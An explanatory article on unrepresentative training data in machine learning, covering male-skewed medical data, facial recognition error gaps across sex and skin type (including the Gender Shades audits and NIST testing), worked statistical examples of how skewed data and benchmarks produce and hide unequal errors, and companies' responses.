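# Unrepresentative training data in machine learning: male-centred medical data and under-represented groups in facial recognition

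## Datasets, groups and error rates

Training data for a machine learning system is unrepresentative when it includes too few of the people on whom the system will be used. Most research on this problem concerns medicine and facial recognition. In medicine, the worry is that doctors and software apply to women findings that come mainly from men, and that collections of medical images include few patients with dark skin. Developers of facial recognition systems gathered photographs of whoever was easy to find online, often celebrities and people in the news, and these people were not a cross-section of the public.

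Researchers in both fields have measured higher error rates for some of these groups. Showing that the missing examples caused the errors requires separate evidence, because doctors may also have diagnosed the same group less carefully, or cameras may have captured it less well.

### Models, labels and benchmarks

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a chest X-ray into an output such as a score for pneumonia. Developers assemble a training set, a collection of examples that usually each carry a recorded answer, called a label. A computer then runs through the examples many times, adjusting the parameters to bring the model's output closer to the labels, so nobody has to write out the rule that connects input to output. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits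 of Technical Fixes*, training a face recognition model raises the similarity score of two photographs of the same person and lowers the score of two photographs of different people. The trained model can then compare faces that were not in the training set.

Labels can be systematically wrong. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) describes software that extracts labels from doctors' written reports. A report on a follow-up scan may omit an already known finding, and the software then records the patient as "negative". Other datasets use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's need for care.

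Developers test a model on examples it has not seen. A benchmark is a fixed set of such examples, with a fixed task and scoring method, that a research community shares to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that researchers treat a benchmark as representing some task or ability. This causes problems because any benchmark is a finite collection from a particular place, and a high score shows only how well a model does on that collection. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) likens benchmarks for "visual understanding" to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world.

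### How 95% accuracy can hide 50%

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and 20% of each group has a disease.

| Group | People | Sick, answer "yes" | Sick, answer "no" (false negative) | Healthy, answer "yes" (false positive) | Healthy, answer "no" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 720 | 100% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
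| All | 1,000 | 190 | 10 | 40 | 760 | 95% |

The false negative rate is the share of sick people whom the model misses. It is 5% overall (10 of 200) but 50% in group B (10 of 20). The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags. It is also 5% overall (40 of 800) but 50% in group B (40 of 80). Medical papers often give the complements of these rates, sensitivity and specificity, which are both 95% overall here. The overall figures in the bottom row look good even though the model is no more accurate than a coin toss for group B.

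Overall accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the benchmark, so changing the mix of groups can change the score. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 77.5% of the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early face dataset, were of men. On that mix, a model that got 98% of the men's images right and 80% of the women's would score about 94%. With equal numbers of each, the same model would score 89%.

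Most models produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the system answers "yes". Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two sick people score 90 and 60, and three healthy people score 70, 40 and 30, the sick person scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.83.

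Two groups with the same AUC can have different error rates. If a second group's scores were all 25 points lower, the order within the group would be the same, so its AUC would also be 0.83. But with a threshold of 50, the system would find both sick people in the original group and only one of the two in the second.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out that the vast majority of biometric systems apply one threshold to everybody. They work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software. They criticise academic studies that compare groups' false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, because this hides how much false positives vary between groups at the threshold a real system would use. They ask for both rates to be reported for each group at that threshold.

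A performance gap is the difference in an error rate or AUC between two groups, whatever its cause. It can be absolute or relative. If a system errs on 2% of men and 4% of women, the absolute gap is two percentage points and the ratio is two. If a better version errs on 1% and 2%, the absolute gap has halved but the ratio is unchanged, so a company and its critics can truthfully disagree about whether the gap has narrowed. Neither measure identifies the cause. Grother and colleagues measured gaps in 189 algorithms but did not train any of them or try to explain the results.

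### Three things a computer can do with a face

Classification uses one photograph to sort a face into a category, such as male or female. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate checks a passport. In identification, an operator submits a photograph, called the probe, to search for a face in a database of many people, called the gallery. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act makes similar distinctions, defining biometric categorisation, verification and identification separately.

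Classification works differently from the other two tasks. A gender classifier sorts faces into built-in categories, while a recognition model, which has no built-in category for any person, converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. Grother and colleagues complain that writers widely cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested. The best-known study of gender classification is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial software.

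The consequences of an error also depend on the task. When a phone's lock screen produces a false negative, the owner has to try again, while a false positive lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

### Representative of whom?

A dataset is representative only with respect to a target population, the people on whom someone will use the system. The volunteers in a population study may stand well for a country's adults and badly for the patients whom doctors refer to a hospital, among whom the disease is more common. The AI Act takes the same line. The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties as regards the people on whom the system is to be used. (The Act applies only in part so far and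 takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.)

A dataset can be "representative" of a given population in at least two senses. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, distinguish a miniature, in which each group has the same share as in the population, from coverage, in which every relevant group is present whatever its share. The two can conflict. If a group makes up 2% of a country, a miniature of 5,000 people contains 100 of its members, and if one in twenty of them has a disease, a model has only about five cases from which to learn how the disease appears in that group. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, make the more general point that a model may perform worse for a small group even when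 researchers sample that group in exact proportion.

A group is under-represented if its share of the dataset is smaller than its share of the target population, or if it has too few examples for a model to learn from. Balancing changes a training set, or the weight of its examples, so that groups count equally. It addresses both problems, but only up to a point, because each further attribute splits the data into smaller groups. In one attempt cited by Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, researchers could balance ImageNet, a large photograph collection, on only one attribute at a time because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures.

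### Four collections that people confuse

"Biased data" can refer to any of four collections of data, and a skew causes different problems in each.

A skewed training set can make a model worse for a group. Showing this requires an experiment that changes the data and keeps everything else fixed. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) trained face models on sets of 70,000 photographs that ranged from all female to all male, and tested them on a balanced set. As the share of men in the training set rose, accuracy rose for men and fell for women.

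A skewed benchmark misleads people about how good a finished model is, and so affects which models they choose, though it does not change the model itself. Chasalow and Levy describe how an unrepresentative benchmark favours models that do well on unrepresentative data. The common practice of testing on a random slice of the original collection does not help, because the slice has the same gaps. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call for test data that match the target population, and they point to chest X-rays, skin images and brain scans, where performance drops when researchers test a model on data from another source.

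Medicine derives its normal ranges, doses and diagnostic cut-offs from reference data, and a skew in those data can reach a machine learning model through its labels. Suppose healthy men have up to 30 units of some protein in their blood and healthy women up to 15, but doctors use a cut-off of 30 for everyone. A woman with 20 units is ill, but doctors will record her as healthy. A model trained on such records will learn the mistake, and adding more women's records labelled with the same cut-off will reinforce it.

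The gallery is where intuition fails most badly, since being over-represented there is a disadvantage. Face models mostly confuse people with others of the same sex and race, so each extra member of a group in the gallery is one more possible false match for that group. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*, give the arithmetic. For a gallery with *n* people from the probe's own group and *m* from another, the chance of at least one false match is

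1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ × (1 − *q*)ᵐ

where *p* is the false match rate for two people of the same group and *q* the rate across groups. In their example *p* is 0.0005 for both groups and *q* is 0.00001, so the system is perfectly even-handed in verification. Put 900 people from one group and 100 from the other in the gallery, and the formula gives a false match in about 36% of searches for the larger group and 6% for the smaller.

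Their measurements with a real model followed the same pattern. In one-to-one comparisons, the model falsely matched women with other women almost four times as often as men with other men. When men made up three quarters of the gallery, the two sexes had nearly the same rate of false identifications, and at 90% the men's rate was higher. The formula does not cover every product. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work by simple one-to-one comparison, and some of these hold the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. It also notes that a group will collect more false positives if the operator searches for its members more often, which depends on neither the model nor the gallery.

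The effects of under-representing a group in both the training and test data can also cancel out. When researchers split one dataset at random, a group that is rare in the training set is also rare in the test set. In identification experiments, the test set also serves as the gallery, the set of faces the model searches for a match. The model is worse at recognising that group, but it has fewer similar faces to confuse. Cherepanova and colleagues found that an audit using such a split can seriously understate a model's bias.

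### Sex, gender, race, ethnicity and skin type

Studies divide people in different ways, and a result for one division may not hold for another. Sex here means the male or female entry in a medical file, passport or police record. Gender is a person's identity or social role, which few datasets record. Gender labels in image datasets are usually an annotator's judgement of how someone looks, so Cherepanova and colleagues use the term "gender presentation". Race is a social category that an official, an annotator or the person has assigned. Ethnicity refers to shared ancestry, culture or language, though medical records often merge it with race. Skin type is a grade of the skin itself, most often on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight.

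Researchers often have to group faces by whatever labels they can get. Grother and colleagues had race labels for US police mugshots but only country of birth for their other photographs. They treated country of birth as a reasonable proxy for race in 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, and did not relate errors to skin tone. Drozdowski and colleagues report results for "dark" and "light" skin from a dataset officially labelled by race. Grading skin tone from photographs is also difficult, because unknown lighting changes how dark a face appears. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it is still unclear which aspects of appearance account for the gaps in face recognition accuracy.

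### Three views of the problem

One view is that models do badly on some groups because the training data contains few examples of them, and that developers should therefore collect more examples from those groups and balance their datasets.

Others argue that labels, measurements and modelling choices matter more than the number of people from each group in the data. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women will still reproduce doctors' missed diagnoses if its labels contain them. Similarly, taking more pictures with a camera that exposes dark skin poorly will not correct the exposure.

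A more radical position is that a system's harm comes from how it is used, and that inclusion in the data is the wrong goal. Collecting more images of faces from a heavily policed group can expose its members to more surveillance, even if the resulting system makes fewer mistakes about them.

These views differ on questions that evidence can at least partly settle. One is whether models inherit the male skew of medical data, and whether adding women's records improves diagnosis for women. Another is how much results suffer when skin tones, ancestries or dialects are missing from the data. A third is whether balanced training sets would even out the errors of face recognition, or whether a different threshold and stricter police rules would do more. The newest dispute is over whether the quantity of data used to train very large models removes the gap between groups.

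## How a skewed dataset produces unequal errors

### How groups go missing

People who build datasets usually collect what is easy to get, which for Labeled Faces in the Wild was news photographs. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues explain in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* that most earlier face databases came from controlled conditions, whereas many uses of face recognition give the operator little control over pose, lighting or background. News photographs supplied that variety, but only for people who get into the news. The creators now warn on the dataset's home page that it covers many groups poorly. It has 13,233 images of 5,749 people. PubFig, a similar collection from Columbia University, has more than four times as many images but only 200 people, so having many images does not guarantee a wide range of faces.

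Medical researchers often use records from a single hospital. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) used notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients from one medical centre, 71% of them white and 2% Asian. They excluded patients who had spent 48 hours or less in intensive care. This was reasonable because they wanted to predict from the first 48 hours of notes, but it left the model with no examples of patients who died or recovered quickly. Drug trials that exclude women leave a similar gap in medical reference data.

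Hospital records also omit people who never reach the hospital. The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Mitigation* guide lists reasons people miss a diagnostic test, such as distance, lack of childcare or time off work, and distrust of medical institutions. The records then misstate how common the disease is among these people. A public service's records can also over-represent people who depend on it heavily.

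Researchers reuse existing datasets, so the gaps in a dataset carry over into later work. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that machine learning research concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives the example of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which researchers have used thousands of times as a practice exercise, although taking part in research had not significantly reduced diabetes in the Pima community.

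The supply of datasets can influence which diseases researchers study. Varoquaux and Cheplygina found many public collections of lung scans but only one public competition on mammograms. Lung cancer's share of all AI papers rose sharply in 2016, while its share of papers in medical oncology stayed about the same. They suspect that lung-scan competitions held around that time contributed to the rise.

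### Seven sources of harm

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) distinguish seven problems, one of which is a shortage of examples. They call each one a "bias", though they admit that the word already has too many meanings.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but they describe an unequal world | Software that learns word meanings from news text links "nurse" with women |
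| Representation bias | The data contain too few people of some kind | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet come from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, though police patrol some communities more heavily |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different rules | General language software takes a local rapper's lyrics for aggression in tweets by young people in Chicago |
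| Learning bias | The training method widens a gap | Making a model more compact costs accuracy mainly on rare kinds of example |
| Evaluation bias | The benchmark does not match the people on whom the system will be used | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% of one common face benchmark and 4.4% of another |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

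Several of these can occur together, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker's model, which predicts from CVs who would make a good lab technician, rates women lower than men. He adds many more women's CVs, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the ratings of the new CVs reflect the same prejudice.

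### Why small groups count for less

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is for one example. In the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the whole training set. If the set contains two groups, A and B, that average is

L(f) = α_A × L_A(f) + α_B × L_B(f)

where *f* is the model, L_A(f) is its average loss on group A's examples, and α_A is group A's share of the training set. The two shares add up to 1. With more groups, the formula has one such term for each.

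Suppose group A supplies 90% of the training examples and group B supplies 10%. A change to the model that lowers A's loss by 1 point and raises B's by 8 points still lowers the average loss, since 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 8. Training that minimises average loss will therefore favour this change.

A group's share of the training data matters much more when the groups need different rules and the model can represent only one. If the same rule works best for A and B, whatever lowers the loss for one will tend to lower it for the other. The main danger for a small group is then that it has too few examples to show what is particular to it.

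### One threshold for men and women

A hypothetical blood test shows how this works. The marker it measures averages 10 in healthy men, 20 in sick men, 6 in healthy women and 14 in sick women. Within each of these four groups, levels follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3. Half of the men and half of the women are sick. The model is not given anyone's sex and can learn only a single threshold, above which it classifies a person as sick.

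When men make up 90% of the training set, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is about 14.6, close to the midpoint of the two male averages. This is 0.6 units, or 0.2 standard deviations, above the average for sick women. In a bell curve, 58% of values lie below that point, so the test misses 58% of sick women. With equal numbers of men and women, the best threshold falls to about 12.2.

| Threshold | Sick men missed | Healthy men flagged | Sick women missed | Healthy women flagged |
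|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6 for everyone (90% men in training) | 4% | 6% | 58% | 0.2% |
| 12.2 for everyone (equal numbers) | 0.5% | 23% | 28% | 2% |
| 15 for men, 10 for women | 5% | 5% | 9% | 9% |

Balancing the data halves the share of sick women whom the test misses, but the test now wrongly flags almost a quarter of healthy men. The combined rate of both errors falls from 29% to 15% for women and rises from 5% to 12% for men. The overall effect depends on who takes the test. The total error rate falls from 17% to 13% in a clinic where half the patients are women, but rises from 7% to 12% in one where 90% are men.

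Separate thresholds for men and women work better for both sexes than the single threshold learned from balanced data. A model could learn them if it had each patient's sex as an input and was flexible enough to use it. Its training set would need enough women to estimate their threshold, but would not have to be balanced.

Even with separate thresholds, women have an error rate of 9% and men 5%. The averages for healthy and sick women are 8 units apart, compared with 10 for men, so the women's curves overlap more and the marker distinguishes healthy from sick women less accurately. A single threshold of 11.9 would give both sexes the same error rate, 13%, but this is higher than either sex's rate with separate thresholds.

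### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues offer a more general way to take a performance gap apart. They divide each group's error into three parts.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available measurements.
- Bias is the error that arises because the chosen type of model cannot express the best rule. The word has its statistical meaning here and does not refer to prejudice.
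- Variance is the error that arises because the model depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. It tends to be larger for a group with few examples.

The gap between groups 1 and 2 is then

gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

where N, B and V are the average noise, bias and variance in each group. The differences can cancel, so a gap of zero does not prove that the model is good for either group.

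In the blood test, the 14.6 threshold gives women an error rate of 29%. Of this, 9 points are noise, which would remain under even the best rule, and 20 points are bias, which comes from using one threshold for both sexes. (This simple subtraction ignores that, for yes-or-no answers, Chen and colleagues' exact formula gives some terms a minus sign, because a departure from the best rule is sometimes right by luck.) Collecting ten million records in the same mix of 90% men and 10% women would reduce neither part, since the best single threshold would still be 14.6.

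Variance appears when the model's threshold is estimated from only a few people. Suppose the model has a separate threshold for women, set halfway between the average values for five healthy women and five sick women. That threshold will typically be about one unit away from the correct value of 10. With 500 healthy and 500 sick women, it will typically be within about a tenth of a unit.

More examples from the same source therefore reduce variance. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires new measurements, such as a second blood marker. Changing the mix of groups can also shift bias from one group to the other, as happened with the balanced blood test.

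Researchers can estimate variance by retraining a model on different samples of the data. But they often cannot estimate noise or bias directly because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, both depend on a comparison with the best possible classifier, which is usually unknown.

Chen and colleagues examined how errors changed as the training set grew. In one test, they used the Adult dataset of 32,561 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much, give or take about six points, and 39% of the men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3% of lower-earning women and 11% of lower-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negatives by 40%. By extending the trend, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points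 in false negatives and about 8 points in false positives, which is no smaller than before. They also estimated more noise for men than for women, meaning that the census variables predicted men's incomes less well.

When researchers used intensive-care data to predict which patients would die in hospital, a group's error did not depend only on its share of the data. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients. Patients recorded as "Other", who made up 15%, had the highest error. Adding more examples narrowed some of the gaps between groups.

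Chen and colleagues conclude that collecting more data often narrows the gap in error rates between groups without reducing accuracy. They do not address biased labels, so their conclusion holds only where the labels are sound.

### What one more example is worth

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, wanted to predict how a group's error would change with the make-up of the training set. They proposed that the error for group *g* is approximately

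σ² / (n_g)^p + τ² / n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the total number from all groups. The number σ² reflects how much the group needs examples of its own, and τ² how much it benefits from everybody's. The exponents *p* and *q* set how quickly the benefits tail off, and δ is an error that no amount of data removes. All five can differ between groups.

The total number of records and the number from each group both matter because groups usually have some things in common and differ in others. For example, a blood marker might rise with age at the same rate in men and women but start from a different level. A model can learn the rate from everyone's records, but it can learn women's starting level only from women's records.

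The number of extra examples needed to reduce a group's error depends heavily on the exponent *p*. If *p* is 0.5, quadrupling the group's examples halves the part of the error that depends on them. Rolf and colleagues estimated values near 0.5 when they sorted pictures of animals and vehicles. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the estimate for patients aged 55 and over was 0.2, so halving that part of the error would take 32 times as many examples.

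If σ² and the exponents are the same for every group, the training set that gives the lowest error over the whole population over-represents small groups, because a group's early examples reduce its error more than later ones do. With *p* equal to 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the data.

This result differs from the blood test, where adding women raised the total error in a mostly male clinic, because in Rolf and colleagues' formula an example from one group can never make the model worse for another. The blood test uses one threshold for both sexes, so adding examples from one sex can make it less accurate for the other.

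Their skin-lesion data also did not fit this assumption. The full training set had 16,965 images, of which 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out cut the training set to little more than half its size, but the AUC on images from the other studies rose slightly, from 0.890 to 0.905.

Rolf and colleagues also varied the mix of two groups in five datasets while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Over a wide middle range of mixes, the overall error hardly changed, although the error for each group could change considerably. In the two image collections, the overall error rose steeply when one group was almost absent.

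They tested reweighting as a substitute for collecting more data. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the training set. If a group makes up half the population but only 1% of the data, the loss on each of its examples is multiplied by 50, so a few unusual examples can strongly affect the result. Importance weighting made little difference on the income data and the records of online students, and it worsened predictions of book ratings. Another method, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, worked better on the images. Both methods helped most when a group was very scarce, but neither helped as much as starting with a good mix of data.

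The formula is less useful for planning. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews from two genres and used it to choose the mix for a larger collection. On average, this gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than using equal numbers or matching population shares. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a collection of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. They warn against reading much into the individual estimates.

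Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, had the same trouble when they fitted the formula to new data. For chest X-rays divided by sex, one estimate of σ was 278 with a standard deviation of 647, and choosing slightly different data points could change the results greatly. They attribute this to groups whose accuracy did not improve as their share of the data rose, which left no curve to fit. They argue that a group's share matters only to the extent that the model represents that group differently from others. They fitted straight lines instead, which show whether a group gains from a larger share and roughly how much, but cannot identify the best mix.

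## The view that missing data is the cause and better data the cure

According to this view, a model works best on the kinds of people most common in its training data, so developers who want it to work for everyone should collect examples from every group. O'Brien (2019) gives a typical version in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, writing that software developed on images of mostly white men will work best on white men. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who was then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, calls such image collections "pale male".

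Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University, makes the same argument about medicine. Medical Xpress (2021) quotes her as saying that the white body and the male body have long been the norm in drug discovery and treatment, and that AI devices must not "fall into that historical pattern". She and James Zou, a Stanford data scientist, regard training data as a major cause of bias. One of their examples is image software that labels an American bride in white as "bride" but a North Indian bride as "performance art" and "costume". They attribute this partly to the narrow geographical range of ImageNet's pictures. They also blame training for overall accuracy, which favours the largest group. They want every training set to come with a summary of who is in it.

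### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence for this view grew out of an art installation that Buolamwini helped to build, in which people moved projected patterns with their heads. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that the installation's commercial face-tracking software was unreliable for darker-skinned users, so a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate the installation in public. In her written testimony to the US Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) recalls that facial analysis software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

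In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first measured the balance of skin types in two existing benchmarks. They graded one photograph of each person on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, counting types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, although its makers had tried to make it geographically diverse. In Adience, a gender classification benchmark, 86.2% of the 2,194 people had lighter skin.

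"Gender Shades" classified faces by skin type rather than race because people of one race can have very different skin tones, and because racial categories change from country to country. The Fitzpatrick scale it used is skewed towards lighter skin. Three of its six steps can apply to people perceived as white, which makes it coarse for everyone else. The paper merged the six steps into two groups, partly because a rating made from a photograph can easily be off by one step.

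They then built a more balanced benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types, and annotators judged gender from names, titles and appearance. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new benchmark, compared with 4.4% of IJB-A.

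In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The table gives the share of each group whose gender the software got wrong.

| System (2017) | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
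| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of each system's errors. For women with the darkest skin type, MIT News reports error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% in two of the systems, which is hardly better than guessing.

Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone does not explain its errors. Nearly all its errors on darker faces were women classified as men. Adding more darker-skinned women to the training set might correct this, but so might changing the classification threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru could not test a different threshold because the companies did not let users change it.

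Poor photographs were another possible explanation for the errors. Almost all the Europeans in the benchmark had lighter skin and most of the Africans had darker skin, and the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits had consistent lighting and pose. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, while no system had an error rate above 5.7% for any other group. The subset contains only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their low error rates are weak evidence. But the gap between darker-skinned women and darker-skinned men is large, and it is based on about 150 women and 190 men from the same parliament.

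"Gender Shades" concluded that image quality did not fully explain the errors. It also acknowledged that skin colour might not be the direct cause, because skin colour can go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training sets.

### How a skewed benchmark hides errors

The make-up of IJB-A shows how developers could have missed such large gaps. If IBM's classifier had made errors at the rates in the table on a benchmark with the same mix of people as IJB-A, its overall error rate would have been

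0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%

where each term is a group's share of the benchmark multiplied by its error rate. On the parliamentarians it was 12.1%. (IJB-A's photographs vary more in pose and lighting, so the real figure would probably have been higher.)

A benchmark's demographic mix also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Eliminating every error on darker-skinned women would have raised the IBM system's overall score by 1.5 percentage points on the IJB-A mix and by 7.4 points on the parliamentarians. A team that relied on the IJB-A mix would have had little reason to fix these errors, even if it had noticed them.

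One widely reported face recognition system had an accuracy of 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of mostly male and white faces, but its developers did not break the figure down by race or gender. Buolamwini told MIT News that benchmarks can give "a false sense of progress".

A benchmark can also leave out the faces on which software fails. Most large face collections start with a face detector, a program that finds faces in photographs. If the detector misses many dark-skinned faces, those faces never enter the benchmark, so later software isn't tested on them. IJB-A avoids this problem because its images were selected without a detector.

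Balancing a dataset on one attribute does not balance it on others. In her testimony, Buolamwini reproduces figures from IBM researchers for seven prominent face datasets. PubFig has slightly more women than men, but 82% of its faces have lighter skin. The share of lighter-skinned faces in the seven datasets ranges from 64.4% in UTKFace to 94.6% in AgeDB.

The criticism of skewed benchmarks is the strongest part of this view because it holds regardless of what caused the errors. Even if the companies' classifiers failed on darker-skinned women for reasons unrelated to training data, a benchmark with few such women would have hidden the failures.

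### What the companies changed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on new versions of the three companies' systems and added two companies the original audit had left out, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

| System | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
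|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

This is the strongest practical argument for the view. Within months, three companies cut their worst error rates by between half and more than nine tenths, without increasing errors for lighter-skinned men. In the hypothetical blood test, by contrast, balancing the data improved results for women but worsened them for men.

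Microsoft and IBM gave data much of the credit for their improved facial recognition, but they changed their models at the same time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the data. When Microsoft announced its update in June 2018, it said that AI technologies are only as good as the data used to train them and that training data should cover a range of skin tones, hairstyles, jewellery and eyewear. Its engineers expanded their training and benchmark data and also improved the classifier, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. Ruchir Puri of IBM told MIT News that IBM's new model had half a million images "with balanced types" and a different underlying neural network.

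How much the audit contributed is also unclear. Puri said IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. Amazon and Kairos did about as badly in 2018 as the audited companies had in 2017, which fits the idea that public criticism speeds up repairs. But nobody had run the same test on those two companies a year earlier, so they may have been improving too.

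A good score on these portraits also does not guarantee a good score elsewhere. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the benchmark with any company, but the original paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune a product to it. IBM tested its new model on a replica and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini, who counted every answer, measured 17.0%.

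### Undisclosed training sets

Neither audit examined the data the companies had used to train their models. Buolamwini and Gebru found a skew in public benchmarks and a performance gap in commercial products. The companies' training sets could plausibly have had a similar skew, since developers often gather faces in similar ways, but none of the three had disclosed its training data.

Buolamwini's version of the view is more cautious than Microsoft's. She acknowledged in her testimony that, without disclosure, "we simply do not know" whether private datasets are more diverse than public ones. She also warned against assuming that more inclusive training sets alone would remove the gaps, because the updated products still did worst on darker-skinned women.

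For face identification, experiments by Cherepanova and colleagues with male and female faces support the claim that missing data is the cause. Other researchers have run similar experiments on chest X-rays.

### The dispute with Amazon

Amazon rejected the follow-up audit. In a January 2019 blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, objected that the audit had tested facial analysis, which includes guessing gender, rather than facial recognition. Amazon's Rekognition offered both, but Wood said they used different technology and training data. He added that the researchers had used an outdated version and had not said what confidence threshold they applied. Amazon recommended a threshold of 99% for police work.

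Wood also reported two tests by his own company, Amazon. In one, Amazon classified the gender of more than 12,000 people, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In the other, it compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Wood did not report how many true matches the software missed at such a high threshold.

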